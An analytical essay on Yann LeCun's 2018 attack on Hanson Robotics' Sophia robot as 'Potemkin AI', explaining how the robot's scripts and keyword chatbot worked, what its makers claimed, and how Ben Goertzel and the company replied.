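# Yann LeCun's 2018 attack on the Sophia robot as "Potemkin AI" and the replies to it

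## How Sophia worked and what was claimed for it before 2018

Sophia is a humanoid robot, a head and torso with a soft, mobile face, which the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics first switched on in February 2016. Over the next two years it appeared on talk shows, on the cover of a fashion magazine and on a panel at the United Nations, and Saudi Arabia declared it a citizen. In January 2018 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, dismissed it as "Potemkin AI", a reference to the legend of the sham villages along Catherine the Great's route. Whether he was right depends on how the robot worked when someone spoke to it and what its makers had claimed it could do.

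### The people and the company

David Hanson, the founder, told Catherine Jewell (2018) in an interview for the World Intellectual Property Organization that he had studied film and animation, worked as a sculptor, developed robots at Disney Imagineering (the division that designs Disney's theme parks) and then taken an interdisciplinary PhD. By the time of the interview, his company had about 50 staff and a business based on renting, leasing and maintaining robots.

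Sophia was the Hanson robot that people wanted to rent. Citing Hanson, Thomas Riccio (2021) reports in *Sophia Robot* that an appearance of one to three days cost $30,000 to $50,000 and a commercial cost $200,000 to $350,000. Riccio is a professor of performance at the University of Texas at Dallas who taught Hanson there and wrote characters for his earlier robots. His account is the fullest from inside the company, and it is a friendly one. He worked on Sophia only from 2018, so he relies on what colleagues told him about the first two years.

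Ben Goertzel, the chief scientist, was responsible for the AI. He has spent his career on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could learn and reason across the full range of human tasks. Nobody had built AGI, and he did not claim to have done so. He was also chief executive of SingularityNET, as Kate Gill noted for the news outlet Cheddar. SingularityNET is a blockchain-based marketplace for AI programs, and Hanson was one of its co-founders. Both men therefore had more than one venture that benefited from Sophia's fame.

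### Three ways of running the robot

In a 2018 blog post, Goertzel listed three control systems that the company had used for Sophia. They differ so much that a true statement about one can be false of another.

With the timeline editor, the robot delivered a script that staff had written in advance. According to Quartz, which interviewed Goertzel in November 2017, machine learning helped to fit facial expressions and pauses to the text. Riccio reprints a script from the same month, which a company writer wrote with the sponsors of an Ernst & Young banking seminar. It includes the human host's lines as well as the robot's, with stage directions for waking up, smiling broadly, looking sad and looking angry. Riccio says that the company reused such scripts at different events and changed the names.

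In chatbot mode, according to Goertzel, Sophia's software replied to what it had just heard by choosing from a large stock of template answers, based on context and "a limited level of understanding". It occasionally took a line from an online source or generated one by a partly random process.

OpenCog, Goertzel's research software for general reasoning, was the ambitious part. He points to two demonstrations from 2016. Sophia held a conversation at an AGI conference, largely using statistical models trained on Philip K. Dick's novels, and a sibling robot called Han worked through some syllogisms, using logic that Goertzel himself calls trivial. OpenCog became stable enough to control the robots in real time only in 2018, after years of work. In a small study in autumn 2017, Sophia still used a fairly simple chatbot script to guide people through meditation.

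Goertzel writes that most of Sophia's public appearances used the timeline editor or chatbot mode. OpenCog can therefore have contributed little to what most audiences saw in 2016 and 2017. According to Quartz, when Sophia was used as a research platform, without prepared witty lines, it could answer questions such as "Is the door open or shut?"

Riccio reports that the company at first scripted 90% of Sophia's events, and later let the robot switch between script and chatbot within one appearance. His source is Jeanne Lim, the company's marketing chief and later its chief executive. He doesn't say how many events the figure covers or when the share fell, but a head of marketing had little reason to exaggerate how much was scripted. Goertzel adds that he and Hanson tended to prefer the modes in which they could not predict the robot's next line. That may well be true of the two of them, though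 clients paying five figures for a keynote presumably felt differently, and it is compatible with the 90% figure.

### One question, from microphone to face

Jim Edwards, founding editor of Business Insider UK, met the robot in November 2017 at Web Summit, a large technology conference in Lisbon. In *An interview with the artificially intelligent robot Sophia*, he reports that he asked it "a few unplanned questions". Chatbot mode almost certainly supplied the replies, because a fixed script could not have. One of his questions was "How do you learn things?" Audrey Brown, Sophia's main character writer before 2018, explained to Riccio how the system would handle such a question.

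Sophia's cameras detected a person's face before anyone spoke. Software tracked the face and compared it with a small set of known faces, about 30 as of 2019. If it found a match, Sophia was programmed to widen its eyes, tilt its head and greet the person by name.

The robot recorded speech and sent the audio file over the internet to Google's speech recognition service, which returned lowercase text without punctuation. The text went into the dialogue program, which Brown calls the chat script and says was on board the robot. The program searched the text for keywords, looked up the stored replies that matched them and picked one, with some variation so that the robot would not keep repeating itself. For a factual question outside its database, such as who is president of Argentina, it could run a web search.

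Writers put tags in the replies to call up facial expressions and head movements at set points. Riccio prints samples from Bina48, an earlier Hanson robot, in which the tags trigger a yawn, a nod, raised eyebrows or an amused look in mid-sentence. Bina48's file of prompts and replies would fill several hundred spreadsheet pages, and Sophia's writers built on the files of such earlier robots. As the software read the chosen reply aloud, more than 30 small motors moved Sophia's head and face to match.

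All of this took a few seconds, which is a long pause in conversation, so the robot ran programmed movements of the head, face and hands while the software worked. People who see a furrowed brow and pursed lips assume that somebody is thinking. When the software found no good match, Sophia said a default line. The writers had also given Sophia a backstory, in which it was very young and "still learning", so that mistakes would seem childlike rather than like malfunctions. Brown was frank about how often Sophia made mistakes. The usual cause was transcription, which favoured American English so strongly that British users sometimes faked the accent, and which could not handle sentences with three or four clauses.

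Sophia replied to Edwards, "What are your opinions on the Bitcoin bubble?" By coincidence, he had sat on a panel about that subject earlier in the day, which he points out the robot could not have known. Goertzel, who was minding Sophia at the conference, agreed that it did not seem to know how it learns things. Edwards reports no explanation from him for the Bitcoin line, but there are ordinary ways the software could have produced it. If the question was transcribed badly or contained no useful keyword, the program would have had to change the subject, and a writer could easily have stocked a line about Bitcoin for a technology conference. Quartz also mentions that chatbot replies could depend on cryptocurrency prices pulled from the internet.

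The rest of the interview was similar. When Edwards asked whether the robot had seen *Blade Runner*, it asked if he meant the book or the film, a question that impressed him. He said the film, and the robot remarked that there were major differences in the story. When he asked what they were, it changed the subject and asked whether he had ever pictured himself hanging out with a robot. This is what one would expect from a program using prepared lines. A single line can be clever because a clever person wrote it, but answering a follow-up question requires some grasp of what was just said.

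When Edwards asked the robot about its job, it replied that it wanted to make a difference and help people "to develop empathy and respect each other". An undated transcript of a promotional video, Coventry University's *Sophia the Robot by Hanson Robotics*, contains the same question and nearly the same answer. Either the line was a stock answer or the video reuses footage of the Lisbon interview, but the transcript does not show which.

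Sophia did contain some AI. The Verge's *Sophia the robot’s co-creator says the bot may not be true AI*, also from November 2017, lists face tracking, emotion recognition and movements generated by deep neural networks, the layered learning systems behind most recent progress in AI. These are all narrow AI, software that does one kind of task. The dialogue, which made people wonder whether Sophia was conscious, was mostly written by people and came mostly from what The Verge calls a simple decision tree, in which the robot replies Y if someone says X. Every unscripted conversation depended on Google's speech recognition.

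### What the public heard

Sophia first became famous in 2016, when Hanson asked the robot on camera at the South by Southwest festival in Texas whether it wanted to destroy humans, and it said it would. The clip got millions of views. According to Riccio, the reply was one of several lines that Brown wrote in the early days, and they drew media attention, as the company intended.

The remark that critics quote most often is Hanson's own. On 25 April 2017 he brought Sophia to *The Tonight Show*, and explained to the host, Jimmy Fallon, that it was a social robot which used AI to see people, understand conversation and form relationships. Quartz transcribes what came next. Fallon asked, half whispering, whether he was saying that the robot was "basically alive", and Hanson answered: "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." (The Verge attributes the exchange to Jimmy Kimmel's programme. That is a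 slip: the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2017), whose snake robot shared the segment, confirms both Fallon and the date.)

Hanson could easily have said no but did not, though it was a comedy show, the phrase was Fallon's, and "basically" is a loose qualifier. Nothing in the segment, as Quartz describes it, would have told viewers where the robot's lines came from. Quartz's own account is a little unclear about this. Quartz writes that Sophia was "being handed the lines" on Fallon's show, and later that chatbot mode was probably in use. Both can be true, since chatbot mode also used prewritten replies.

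On 11 October 2017 Sophia was a panellist at a UN meeting on technology and development. It was the first humanoid robot to take part in an official UN meeting, according to the United Nations' *The Future of Everything* (2017), a summary by the meeting's chairs. Amina Mohammed, the Deputy Secretary-General, asked what the UN could do for people without electricity or the internet. Sophia's reply opened with a quotation from the novelist William Gibson about the future being unevenly distributed, and the exchange drew big applause, as UN News' *At UN, robot Sophia joins meeting on artificial intelligence and sustainable development* (2017) records. Quartz includes the UN lines among those that people had supplied to the robot.

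Mohammed had first asked what Sophia could do better than humans. IBTimes UK's *Watch social robot Sophia talk about artificial intelligence at the UN* quotes it as saying, in part, that it could "understand speech and meaning behind words". It added that it was only starting to grasp the simplest elements of social and emotional intelligence. If staff wrote the answer, the company was telling diplomats that Sophia understood meaning. A few weeks later, Goertzel said in Quartz that "she doesn't understand everything she's saying." By September 2018 Hanson was telling Jewell, much more cautiously, that the software gave Sophia "rudimentary understanding".

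Hanson himself told delegates at the UN meeting that AI was becoming more and more human, though he also called robots a new form of animation art. In an interview the same day, UN News' *A robot’s ‘father’ discusses progress in artificial intelligence and reveals a future* (2017), he spoke of developing "life forms" with simulated hormones and breathing, which would eventually explore their place in the world on their own. Most of this was about the future, but a listener with a talking robot in front of them might have taken it as a description of the present.

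On 25 October 2017 Sophia was on stage at the Future Investment Initiative, a Saudi investment conference in Riyadh, with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin as moderator. During what DW calls a stilted conversation, Sorkin announced that he had just learned Sophia had been awarded "the first Saudi citizenship for a robot". Sophia replied that it felt "very honored and proud for this unique distinction". Fortune (2017) reported the next day that no country had given a robot citizenship before.

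Riccio says that the announcement caught Hanson off guard, that the Saudis never defined what the citizenship meant, and that it had no legal status. Sophia's smooth acceptance is odd if everyone was surprised. A keyword program is unlikely to have a ready answer to becoming a citizen, so somebody probably wrote that line beforehand or typed it on the spot, and Riccio does not say who. He says that the women on Sophia's writing team objected strongly and lobbied the company to give the citizenship back. The company kept it, and in November told Quartz that it was still waiting for the formal documents.

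During these months Goertzel described Sophia more soberly than Hanson had on national television, but he did so in a transhumanist magazine and on two technology and business news sites. Soon after the Saudi announcement, he wrote an article for *H+ Magazine* that set out the software behind the robot. He told Quartz that the closest popular relative of the dialogue system was probably Siri, Apple's voice assistant. He told The Verge that "None of this is what I would call AGI". He admitted it was "not ideal" that some people thought otherwise, though he saw advantages in the mistake. When The Verge asked how this squared with Hanson's phrase "basically alive", he replied that Hanson was an artist who spoke from the heart and did not always phrase things as Goertzel would.

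## LeCun's tweet and Facebook post, January 2018

In December 2017 Tech Insider, Business Insider's technology brand, published a video interview with Sophia. According to the investment news site ETF Trends, the interviewer was Steve Kovach, a senior correspondent at Business Insider. ETF Trends introduced Sophia as the robot that once said it wanted to destroy humans, a remark it had made nearly two years earlier. Business Insider had already published another interview with Sophia, by Jim Edwards in Lisbon, which went viral on Facebook in November, as Maiman reported in *Watch this viral video of Sophia*.

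Kovach was probably talking to the chatbot, because Goertzel told Business Insider that Sophia ran it when speaking to journalists. But in the list of control systems that Riccio reprints, Goertzel says the company occasionally used the timeline editor for interviews if the questions came in advance, so Sophia may have been following a script.

### The exchange

On 4 January 2018 LeCun shared the video on Twitter. "This is to AI as prestidigitation [sleight of hand] is to real magic," he wrote. He suggested calling it "Cargo Cult AI", "Potemkin AI" or "Wizard-of-Oz AI", and described it as "complete bullsh*t (pardon my French)". He also accused the publisher of taking part in the deception, writing, "Tech Insider: you are complicit in this scam."

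In the tweet, LeCun called the outlet an accomplice and did not mention Hanson Robotics, though the accomplice could only have been the company's. He had some grounds for accusing the outlet. Edwards had found in November that Sophia could not handle simple follow-up questions, and he had said so on Business Insider's own site, so by December the publisher had no excuse for treating the robot as a mystery.

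Business Insider reported the tweet, although the story was awkward for the publication. Shona Ghosh's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'* (2018), which the Indian edition dates to 6 January, quotes the whole tweet, including the accusation, and makes clear that the interview was Business Insider's. The article has no comment from Kovach or any editor. It opens by listing "threats to destroy all humans" among Sophia's claims to fame and ends by offering readers Business Insider's most recent interview with the robot.

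LeCun did not respond when Business Insider asked him to elaborate, so Ghosh had to guess what he meant. She wrote that his criticism "appears to be" that Sophia was nowhere near human-level AI and was more like a chatbot that did not understand what it was doing. The chatbot comparison is a fair reading of the tweet, but the tweet does not mention human-level intelligence. Adding that claim made the criticism easier for Sophia's makers to answer. Goertzel could truthfully reply that he had never claimed human-level intelligence for Sophia, which left the "scam" accusation largely unanswered.

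On 7 January Sophia's Twitter account replied to LeCun. GearBrain's *Sophia the robot is a scam and a 'bulls**t puppet'* reprints the tweet, which begins by saying that Sophia is "a bit hurt" by LeCun's "recent negative remarks around my AI". The tweet also says that Sophia is learning from new experiences and that people should support research towards a better world, and includes the sentence "I do not pretend to be who I am not."

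A person wrote that, as The Verge stated at the time, and the company's later publicity is consistent with this. In an FAQ with a 2023 copyright date, Hanson Robotics offers advertisers the chance to tell their brand's story "through Sophia's character on social media" to almost 500,000 followers. Riccio lists a June 2018 script of his own, for a conference in London, titled "Sophia responds to Yann LeCun". The account also feuded with the model and television personality Chrissy Teigen in January 2018, according to The Daily Dot.

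LeCun answered on Facebook ten days later, on Wednesday 17 January. He called the tweet "more BS from the (human) puppeteers behind Sophia" and said that the comments under it showed how many people the performance was deceiving. The passages that the press quoted criticised Sophia's makers but, unlike his own earlier tweet, not Tech Insider. The phrase "bulls**t puppet" in GearBrain's headline seems to combine a word from that earlier tweet with one from the Facebook post.

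The Verge covered the post the next day. Techyes' *Facebook's head of AI really hates Sophia the robot* is a copy of that article, but omits "(and with good reason)" from the end of the original headline. The writer openly took a side, counting himself among the journalists who had tried to explain that Sophia was less sophisticated than it looked. He complained that Hanson Robotics "consistently exaggerate the bot's abilities", and thought Tech Insider's interview had played into the fantasy of a semi-sentient machine. The Daily Dot and GearBrain both concluded that LeCun had a point.

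### Conjuring, and three labels

LeCun's comparison with conjuring is less damning than it sounds. A conjuror uses ordinary means to make something impossible appear to happen, which fairly describes a robot that furrows its brow while its software waits for a transcript. But people at a magic show know they are watching tricks, so the show is a scam only if the performer claims that the powers are real or is happy for others to claim it. The first line of LeCun's tweet is about how the robot worked and the last is about how people presented it, so he could have been right about one and wrong about the other.

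Taken literally, LeCun's comparison is also a larger concession than he can have intended. Real magic does not exist, and conjuring is the only kind anyone can do. In 2018 one could say something similar about AGI, but not about narrow AI, which existed and was in use in parts of Sophia's software.

"Cargo Cult AI" refers to Pacific islanders who, in the usual telling, built imitation airstrips after the Second World War in the hope that planes would return with goods. The physicist Richard Feynman made "cargo cult" a standard insult for work that looks like science but lacks its substance. The islanders in the story are sincere, so if LeCun meant the label strictly, he was accusing Sophia's makers of fooling themselves, which conflicts with the word "scam". The label hardly fits the timeline editor, since nobody who types out a robot's speech expects that to make the robot intelligent. It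 fits the chatbot, with its programmed pauses and thoughtful looks, a little better. Whether it fits OpenCog depends on whether Goertzel's approach to general reasoning could ever have worked, and LeCun gives no argument about that in his tweet.

The cargo cult label does fit Hanson's own philosophy, which resembles building an airstrip in the hope that a plane will come. Riccio quotes him as saying that if the company made Sophia "only about the reality of robots today", it could not deliver the truth, and that "through fiction comes greater truth". In Riccio's summary, Hanson wants to dream and will the future into existence.

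In calling Sophia "Potemkin AI", LeCun alleged that it was a front with little behind it, put up to impress an important visitor. This is the best of his three labels. It describes the timeline editor well. Goertzel later confirmed that Sophia was running a script when it told the United Nations that it could understand the meaning behind words. The label is half right about chatbot mode, which had some narrow AI behind it, though much less than the front suggested. It is least fair to OpenCog, which could reason a little, but few audiences ever saw it. Riccio comes close to agreeing with LeCun. He admits that writing scripts for the robot "undermines the claim and veracity of her AI functionality", and he asks himself whether he is "complicit in the ruse". LeCun had also called Tech Insider "complicit".

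The Potemkin legend does not fit Sophia in one respect, because the person fooled in the legend is the empress, who is also the patron. Sophia's corporate patrons often helped write the script, so they knew what was behind the façade. If anyone was fooled, it was the audiences in the room and at home.

"Wizard-of-Oz AI" is the most specific label and the easiest to check. It refers to the children's story in which the wizard turns out to be an ordinary man working a machine from behind a screen. Robotics researchers use the name for a respectable method. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) defines it as presenting a robot as autonomous while "a hidden human" controls it remotely, and found 24 studies that used it, more than any other approach. The label does not cover a speech written in advance, however little the robot adds to it, because the writer isn't controlling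 the robot as it speaks. It also doesn't cover tweets by staff, because no robot takes part in them.

That rules out the timeline editor. It also rules out the chatbot and OpenCog, unless somebody was secretly choosing the replies. Riccio describes scripts, chatbot conversation and a "hybrid" that moves between them, but no hidden operator who spoke through Sophia. He does report other things that reflect badly on the company, such as the robot's breakdowns and the "corporate blather" it delivered for sponsors, so his silence is some evidence that there was no such operator, at least from 2018 on.

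Staff did sometimes watch a conversation and step in. *Loving AI* (Goertzel, Mossbridge and colleagues, 2017) describes a meditation study from September 2017 in which ten people each spent 10 to 15 minutes in a room with Sophia and a videographer. The team sat in the corridor and followed the transcript on a laptop. The software gave an instruction, waited for a set time or until the person spoke, then gave the next one. With the ninth participant it fell silent, and eight minutes passed before anyone outside noticed. Eddie Monroe, who led the technical work, saw through the window in the door that the man and the robot were facing each other with their eyes closed. A colleague had programmed Sophia the night before to copy people's blinks. Monroe hesitated to disturb them, then prompted the robot to continue. Someone secretly controlling Sophia's speech would have noticed the silence, so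 Monroe was supervising a program and restarting it after it stalled.

The company's later descriptions suggest a more active role for human operators. *Sophia*, an undated Hanson Robotics page written in the robot's voice, says that its conversations in hybrid mode are sometimes scripted by writers and "navigated semi-autonomously with human assistance". It compares this arrangement to telerobotics, the remote control of robots. According to the 2023 list of questions, Sophia's prepared speeches combine scripted dialogue with AI "moderated by a robot technician". But the robot operator interviewed in Hanson Robotics' *Meet the Team* describes his job as transporting, setting up and protecting Sophia, which he says "primarily operates on her own".

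These accounts are compatible, because "moderated" and "navigated" are vague. They could describe a technician who picks the robot's next reply from a menu, which is partway to live control, or one who only presses a key to start the next line of a speech. The list of questions also dates from years after LeCun's tweet, and the undated page probably does too. The most suspicious episode from before January 2018 is Sophia's smooth acceptance of Saudi citizenship, which somebody may have typed live. That is weak evidence for a label that implies routine deception by live control. LeCun may have meant only that people were behind what Sophia said, which was true, though they had mostly done their work before the show.

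### "It's a puppet"

LeCun explained his objection more clearly in the Facebook post than in the tweet. He acknowledged that Sophia was "mechanically sophisticated" but called it an "animatronic puppet" that had "no feeling, no opinions, and zero understanding of what it says". He added that it was not hurt.

He was right about the hurt. The robot had not written the tweet and could not be upset by a remark on Twitter. Goertzel and colleagues list a new "model of motivation and emotion" among the software for their meditation study, but a program does not feel anything merely because it tracks a simulated mood to choose a facial expression, and they offer no evidence that the robot felt anything.

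Sophia's lines expressed its writers' real opinions. Riccio reprints lines that staff added to the chatbot between January and March 2018, during the quarrel. In them Sophia says that women deserve to be safe and respected at work, supports the UN's development goals and asks how people can work together without turning on each other "like rabid squirrels". Riccio says openly that the robot gave a mostly female writing team an international platform for its own concerns.

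"Zero understanding" is harder to judge, since Goertzel did claim a little understanding for the chatbot. When Sophia recited a script, it understood nothing. A program that matches keywords to stored replies does slightly more than recite, though most people would not call that understanding. LeCun was very nearly right about what Sophia said in public, which was his subject, but "zero" is too strong for Sophia as a research platform.

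### Whether people were deceived

LeCun claimed in the post that "many people" believed the act, and as evidence he quoted one reply to the "a bit hurt" tweet. In it, a user called Ghost told Sophia not to take the remarks personally, said that humans like LeCun make them "out of ignorance", and ended with "I love you, Sophia." The Verge found another user who asked whether Sophia or someone at Hanson Robotics wrote the tweets. When somebody asked if the question was serious, the user replied "Idk, had no idea, that is why I am asking", and pointed out that the robot had talked about Elon Musk's tweets in an interview. GearBrain quotes the same person, so the two articles together add only one case.

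Ghost may have been sincere or may have been playing along, as people do when they write to a fictional detective. The second user is better evidence because they were asking for information. They followed the story and had seen Sophia interviewed, but still could not tell whether the robot was running its own Twitter account. Even so, they were confused but not yet deceived. These two users show that the presentation could mislead people, but not how often it did, and people who reply to a robot's tweets are not a representative sample of the public. To support "many", LeCun would have needed a survey asking ordinary viewers what they thought Sophia could do.

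There are other signs that LeCun was right, though each has a weakness. London Speaker Bureau Asia, a speaker-booking agency, says in an undated listing that Sophia "possesses superhuman intelligence". This is false, and event organisers read such listings, but the claim is the agency's and not the company's. Giulio Di Sturco, a photographer who worked with the robot, told National Geographic that he "had to step back and realize" that it was not human. He did realise it, so his illusion was milder than the one LeCun described. Riccio reports that tens of thousands of people in Mumbai prayed to Sophia as if it were the image of a god in a temple. However, he had not yet joined the team at the time, the number sounds high, and people can pray to an image without thinking that it understands English.

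Riccio defends Sophia as a work of art but sees the same danger as LeCun. He writes that with robots like this one, people "can be lulled into thinking robots think and feel on their own".

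## The replies from Goertzel and Hanson Robotics

Ben Goertzel made most of the replies, speaking more for himself than for Hanson Robotics. Business Insider printed his first answer in January 2018, in its report on LeCun's tweet. He gave a longer and more candid one in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020). The part about the robot also circulates as a separate clip, the AI Podcast's *Sophia is not AGI*. He made other arguments in November 2017, when journalists were already putting much the same complaint to him.

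Hanson Robotics seems never to have issued a formal statement about LeCun. The closest it came was the "a bit hurt" tweet of 7 January and the script that Riccio wrote for a London conference on 12 June. In the excerpts that Riccio prints, the robot calls each of its public appearances an experiment, asks what makes an emotion true or false, and suggests that evoking emotions and provoking ideas may be its role for now. None of this answers the accusation that its makers were misleading people. The robot even comes close to agreeing with LeCun when it tells the audience that its social presence really belongs to "the humans who control the physical space". It was also an odd choice of spokesman, because LeCun had complained that people were putting words in its mouth, and Riccio had scripted this reply.

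### "Never human-level"

Goertzel told Business Insider that he had never pretended Sophia was close to human-level intelligence, and his public remarks from the previous autumn support this. But Hanson had called Sophia "basically alive," which is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's denial, and Business Insider quoted the remark alongside it.

Goertzel had already excused that phrase to The Verge in November as an artist's way of talking, adding that he did not think Hanson ever said anything "just from a marketing or PR standpoint". The Verge still called the phrase "grossly misleading". Hanson could have meant what he said and still misled viewers who believed him, but his sincerity would count against the word "scam", which implies intent to deceive.

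Goertzel was franker in 2020, when he told Fridman that he had not agreed with everything Hanson had said or done about Sophia, and joked that Hanson didn't agree with all of it either. As the company's chief scientist, he had pressed it to be more open about how the robot worked, and he thought he had had some influence.

The denial also conveniently addresses only the claim of human-level intelligence. Many of the claims made for Sophia were weaker than that but still presented it as more than a puppet. For example, the robot told the United Nations, from a script, that it could understand the meaning behind words. A delegate could have been badly misled by this without believing that Sophia was as clever as a person. Futurism's *You Have No Idea What Artificial Intelligence Really Does* says that the company never officially claimed AGI, but that adoring and uncritical press coverage helped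 the company grow.

### Whose narrow AI is real

In his next, sharper reply, Goertzel told Business Insider that the software controlling Sophia was not human-level general intelligence, "but neither is anything Facebook is doing", and that the same was true of Google. He found it outrageous that LeCun treated his own narrow AI work at Facebook as real AI and the narrow AI inside Sophia as fake.

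Goertzel said that Facebook's AI and Sophia's both fell short of the same standard. He did not say that they were at about the same level, as some later summaries claim. LeCun had not mentioned Facebook's AI in the tweet. He had compared Sophia with "real magic" without saying what that was, and Goertzel made the obvious guess that he meant Facebook's AI.

Goertzel was right that Sophia contained some AI. He explained it best in 2020, when he compared the robot's software to what engineers call a "walking skeleton". To build one, engineers make a crude version of every part, connect the parts so that the whole system runs, and then improve each part, rather than finishing one part before starting the next. Sophia's team did this with simple components for seeing, hearing, moving, remembering and learning. Goertzel said that Sophia had no AGI, but that "there's a lot of AI in there."

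He also acknowledged that the parts worked poorly. Glare confused the cameras, and speech recognition handled Hong Kong accents so badly that the robot "always sounded stupid". He had told The Verge in 2017 that Sophia was "absolutely cutting-edge" in the way it combined perception, action and dialogue. That claim is about integration and could be true even if every component was ordinary. The Verge itself concluded that Sophia was no toy but was not groundbreaking in the way that work from DeepMind or university laboratories was.

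None of this answers the accusation of deception, because a robot can use real AI and still be presented misleadingly. Facebook could use narrow AI to recognise faces in photographs without suggesting that the software was anyone's friend, whereas Sophia's makers used it to recognise a face and then had the robot greet that person as an acquaintance. The techniques might be equally real in both cases, but only the second invites people to imagine someone behind them. LeCun left himself open to this reply by attacking the robot's technology and its presentation in the same few lines, and Goertzel answered only the criticism of the technology, which was the weaker one.

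### Jealousy, and Facebook's own record

Goertzel also told Business Insider that the hostility came from "jealous people in AI or the tech world" who wondered why nobody was paying attention to their technology. LeCun ran AI research at one of the most talked-about companies in the world, so he was unlikely to feel ignored. Even if he was jealous, he could still have been right that Sophia was a puppet.

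Goertzel later gave a much better explanation of the annoyance. He told Fridman that he would probably have been very annoyed by Sophia himself if he had not known Hanson. He would have thought that its makers were tricking people into believing it was an AGI, and that researchers trying to raise money to build one would now meet people who thought it already existed. He believed that he would have calmed down once he understood Hanson's intentions, whereas LeCun had stayed angry. But the worry about funding depends on what the public believes, regardless of Hanson's intentions.

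In its summary of the January interview, Business Insider highlighted his counter-attack on Facebook. He said Facebook was collecting everyone's personal data and using machine learning to put Russian fake news on everyone's page "to make them vote for Donald Trump", and now wanted to pick on a startup for making a lovable robot. Business Insider immediately corrected him, noting that Facebook estimated 150 million Americans, not everyone, had seen misinformation relating to the election, and that it was a stretch to say this had forced anybody to vote for Trump.

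In 2020 he made the point more carefully, without mentioning the Russians. He said Facebook was using machine learning to push people towards "vapid consumerism and political extremism", and asked why LeCun's ethics allowed that but not a theatrical robot that drew "some foolish people" into its illusion. This is a fair question to ask LeCun, though LeCun ran the research laboratory and not the news feed. It is worthless as a defence of Sophia, because the robot could be misleading people even if Facebook were far worse than Hanson Robotics. The question is also an admission that Sophia was misleading some people.

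Goertzel then implicitly conceded that the criticism had some merit. He said he would have felt "much more humbled by it" had it come from Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered deep learning alongside LeCun but did not work for a company like Facebook, though he added that Bengio was too nice to trash other people's work for no good reason. Goertzel said he bore LeCun no grudge and would happily work with him, but was also glad to play "the media banter game" if LeCun wanted to.

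### The "smaller error"

Goertzel argued to The Verge in November 2017 that the illusion does some good. For most of his career, he said, people had thought human-level AI was hopeless, and now half the public thought it had arrived. He expected it in five to ten years, so he considered believing it was already here "a smaller error" than believing it would never come.

Goertzel is right if the error is measured in years. On his forecast, someone who thinks AGI exists today is wrong by five or ten years, and someone who thinks it will never exist is wrong by an infinite number. That forecast runs to November 2027 and looks much less eccentric now than when he made it. But someone deciding whether to confide in a robot, invest in it or give it a passport needs to know what that robot is like now, and for that purpose the person who says "never" is much closer to the truth. Goertzel also leaves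 out the option of telling people that AGI may come soon and that Sophia isn't it, which is what he told The Verge.

Goertzel preferred showing people the robot to explaining the research because nobody followed the explanation. If he talked about using probabilistic logic to prune "backward chaining inference trees" (roughly, working back from a conclusion to find what would support it, and dropping the unpromising routes), people had no idea what he meant. If he showed them "a beautiful smiling robot face", they got the feeling that AGI might be near. The face no doubt had that effect, but its smile came from Hanson's sculpture and a set of small motors, and would have been just as beautiful without a logic engine. People would have had the same feeling whether or not the research was going well, so the feeling was not evidence of progress.

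He also offered a plainer reason. Big technology companies were absorbing the talent and interest in AI, and a famous robot could draw attention and funding to a small firm. "What does a startup get out of having massive international publicity?" he asked. "This is obvious." His answer is refreshingly honest, but it explains why the company would want the illusion to continue without justifying it. Hanson told Futurism something similar. He thought it unfortunate when people believed Sophia could do more or less than it could, but he didn't mind the benefits of the extra hype.

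The Verge returned to the optimism argument after LeCun's Facebook post, in the article that Techyes copies. It called the argument "clever framing", because anyone who criticises Sophia then looks like an overly literal bore who is criticising optimism about AI. One commenter under LeCun's post had already jokingly compared him to the scientists in an old story in the satirical newspaper The Onion who dash hopes of life on Mars. The Verge replied that being accurate about a technology with such large consequences does not make anyone a spoilsport, and that inspiring people by fundamentally misleading them may only give them a fantasy.

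Goertzel also saw public debate as a benefit. He told Quartz that people who said Sophia was not intelligent enough to be a citizen would have to say how intelligent a citizen must be, and that he was happy to see that conversation grow. The question is real, but people who overestimate the robot start the conversation from a false example. By June 2018 he himself called such questions "somewhat peripheral" and likely to seem interesting only for a short time. He made a weaker argument to The Verge, saying that in Saudi Arabia, giving a robot rights seemed to go along with increases in human rights, such as the decision to let women drive. The king had announced that decision a month before Sophia became a citizen.

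### Telling people how it works

In his June 2018 blog post, Goertzel put the ethical problem better than most of his critics had. He asked whether it was enough for Sophia's creators "to post clear information online", or whether they had a moral responsibility to work harder at correcting people's mistakes. He then said that this was not what fascinated him about robots and turned to other topics.

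Goertzel returned to the question of whether Sophia misled people in his conversation with Fridman. He said the company should be transparent and thought it had been. He had described the three control systems in a magazine article and on television, and he said it was easier to find out how Sophia worked than how Facebook's AI did. But even after somebody explained the robot on stage, the people who then talked to it credited it with more agency and consciousness than it had. On whether its makers should "keep fooling them when they want to be fooled", he thought they could, because the whole media industry did so and "we are fooling people 100% toward a good end."

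When Goertzel argued for more openness, Hanson did not much object, but predicted that people would not care how the robot worked because they wanted "to be drawn into the illusion". Goertzel came to think Hanson was completely right. He had made the same point in January 2018, when he told Business Insider that people want to relate to Sophia as a character even if someone tells them it doesn't understand.

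Goertzel's main evidence concerned a different robot, Hanson's copy of the science fiction writer Philip K. Dick. Some years before the interview, his team had invited people in Austin, Texas, to talk to the robot while a friend of Goertzel's controlled it from another room. The team told the visitors only that it would film the conversation. Afterwards it showed them the operator in the back room. According to Goertzel, the visitors would not believe it. They allowed that the man might have been typing, but said that the spirit of Dick had been animating his mind as he typed. Goertzel added that a small part of him thought they were right.

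Goertzel's story does not show what he wanted it to. By his account, the visitors accepted the important fact, that a man in the next room might have been typing the robot's words. They kept a belief about spirits, which a disclosure about robotics could not refute. The team also told them only after they had enjoyed the conversation and formed an attachment, so the episode is little evidence of how people react when they know beforehand. Goertzel gives no numbers, and the people who came to talk to a robot Philip K. Dick were probably readers of his books, who may not react as others would.

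The episode is also an example of what LeCun called "Wizard-of-Oz AI", though with a different robot. People close to the company had therefore used the method, but in Austin they at least disclosed it at the end.

Goertzel's argument confuses warming to Sophia with believing that it understands English. He pointed out that people queue for photographs with the robot after every talk, but people also queue for photographs with Mickey Mouse. Knowing how a robot works may not stop people from warming to its face, which is harmless, but it might still prevent that belief.

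Goertzel, the chief scientist, also admitted that he could not always tell which of the three systems was running. He could work it out in half an hour, but not in three or four minutes. A television viewer watching a short clip therefore had no chance of telling. The clip itself had to include the explanation, and an online article in a magazine for transhumanists could not replace it.

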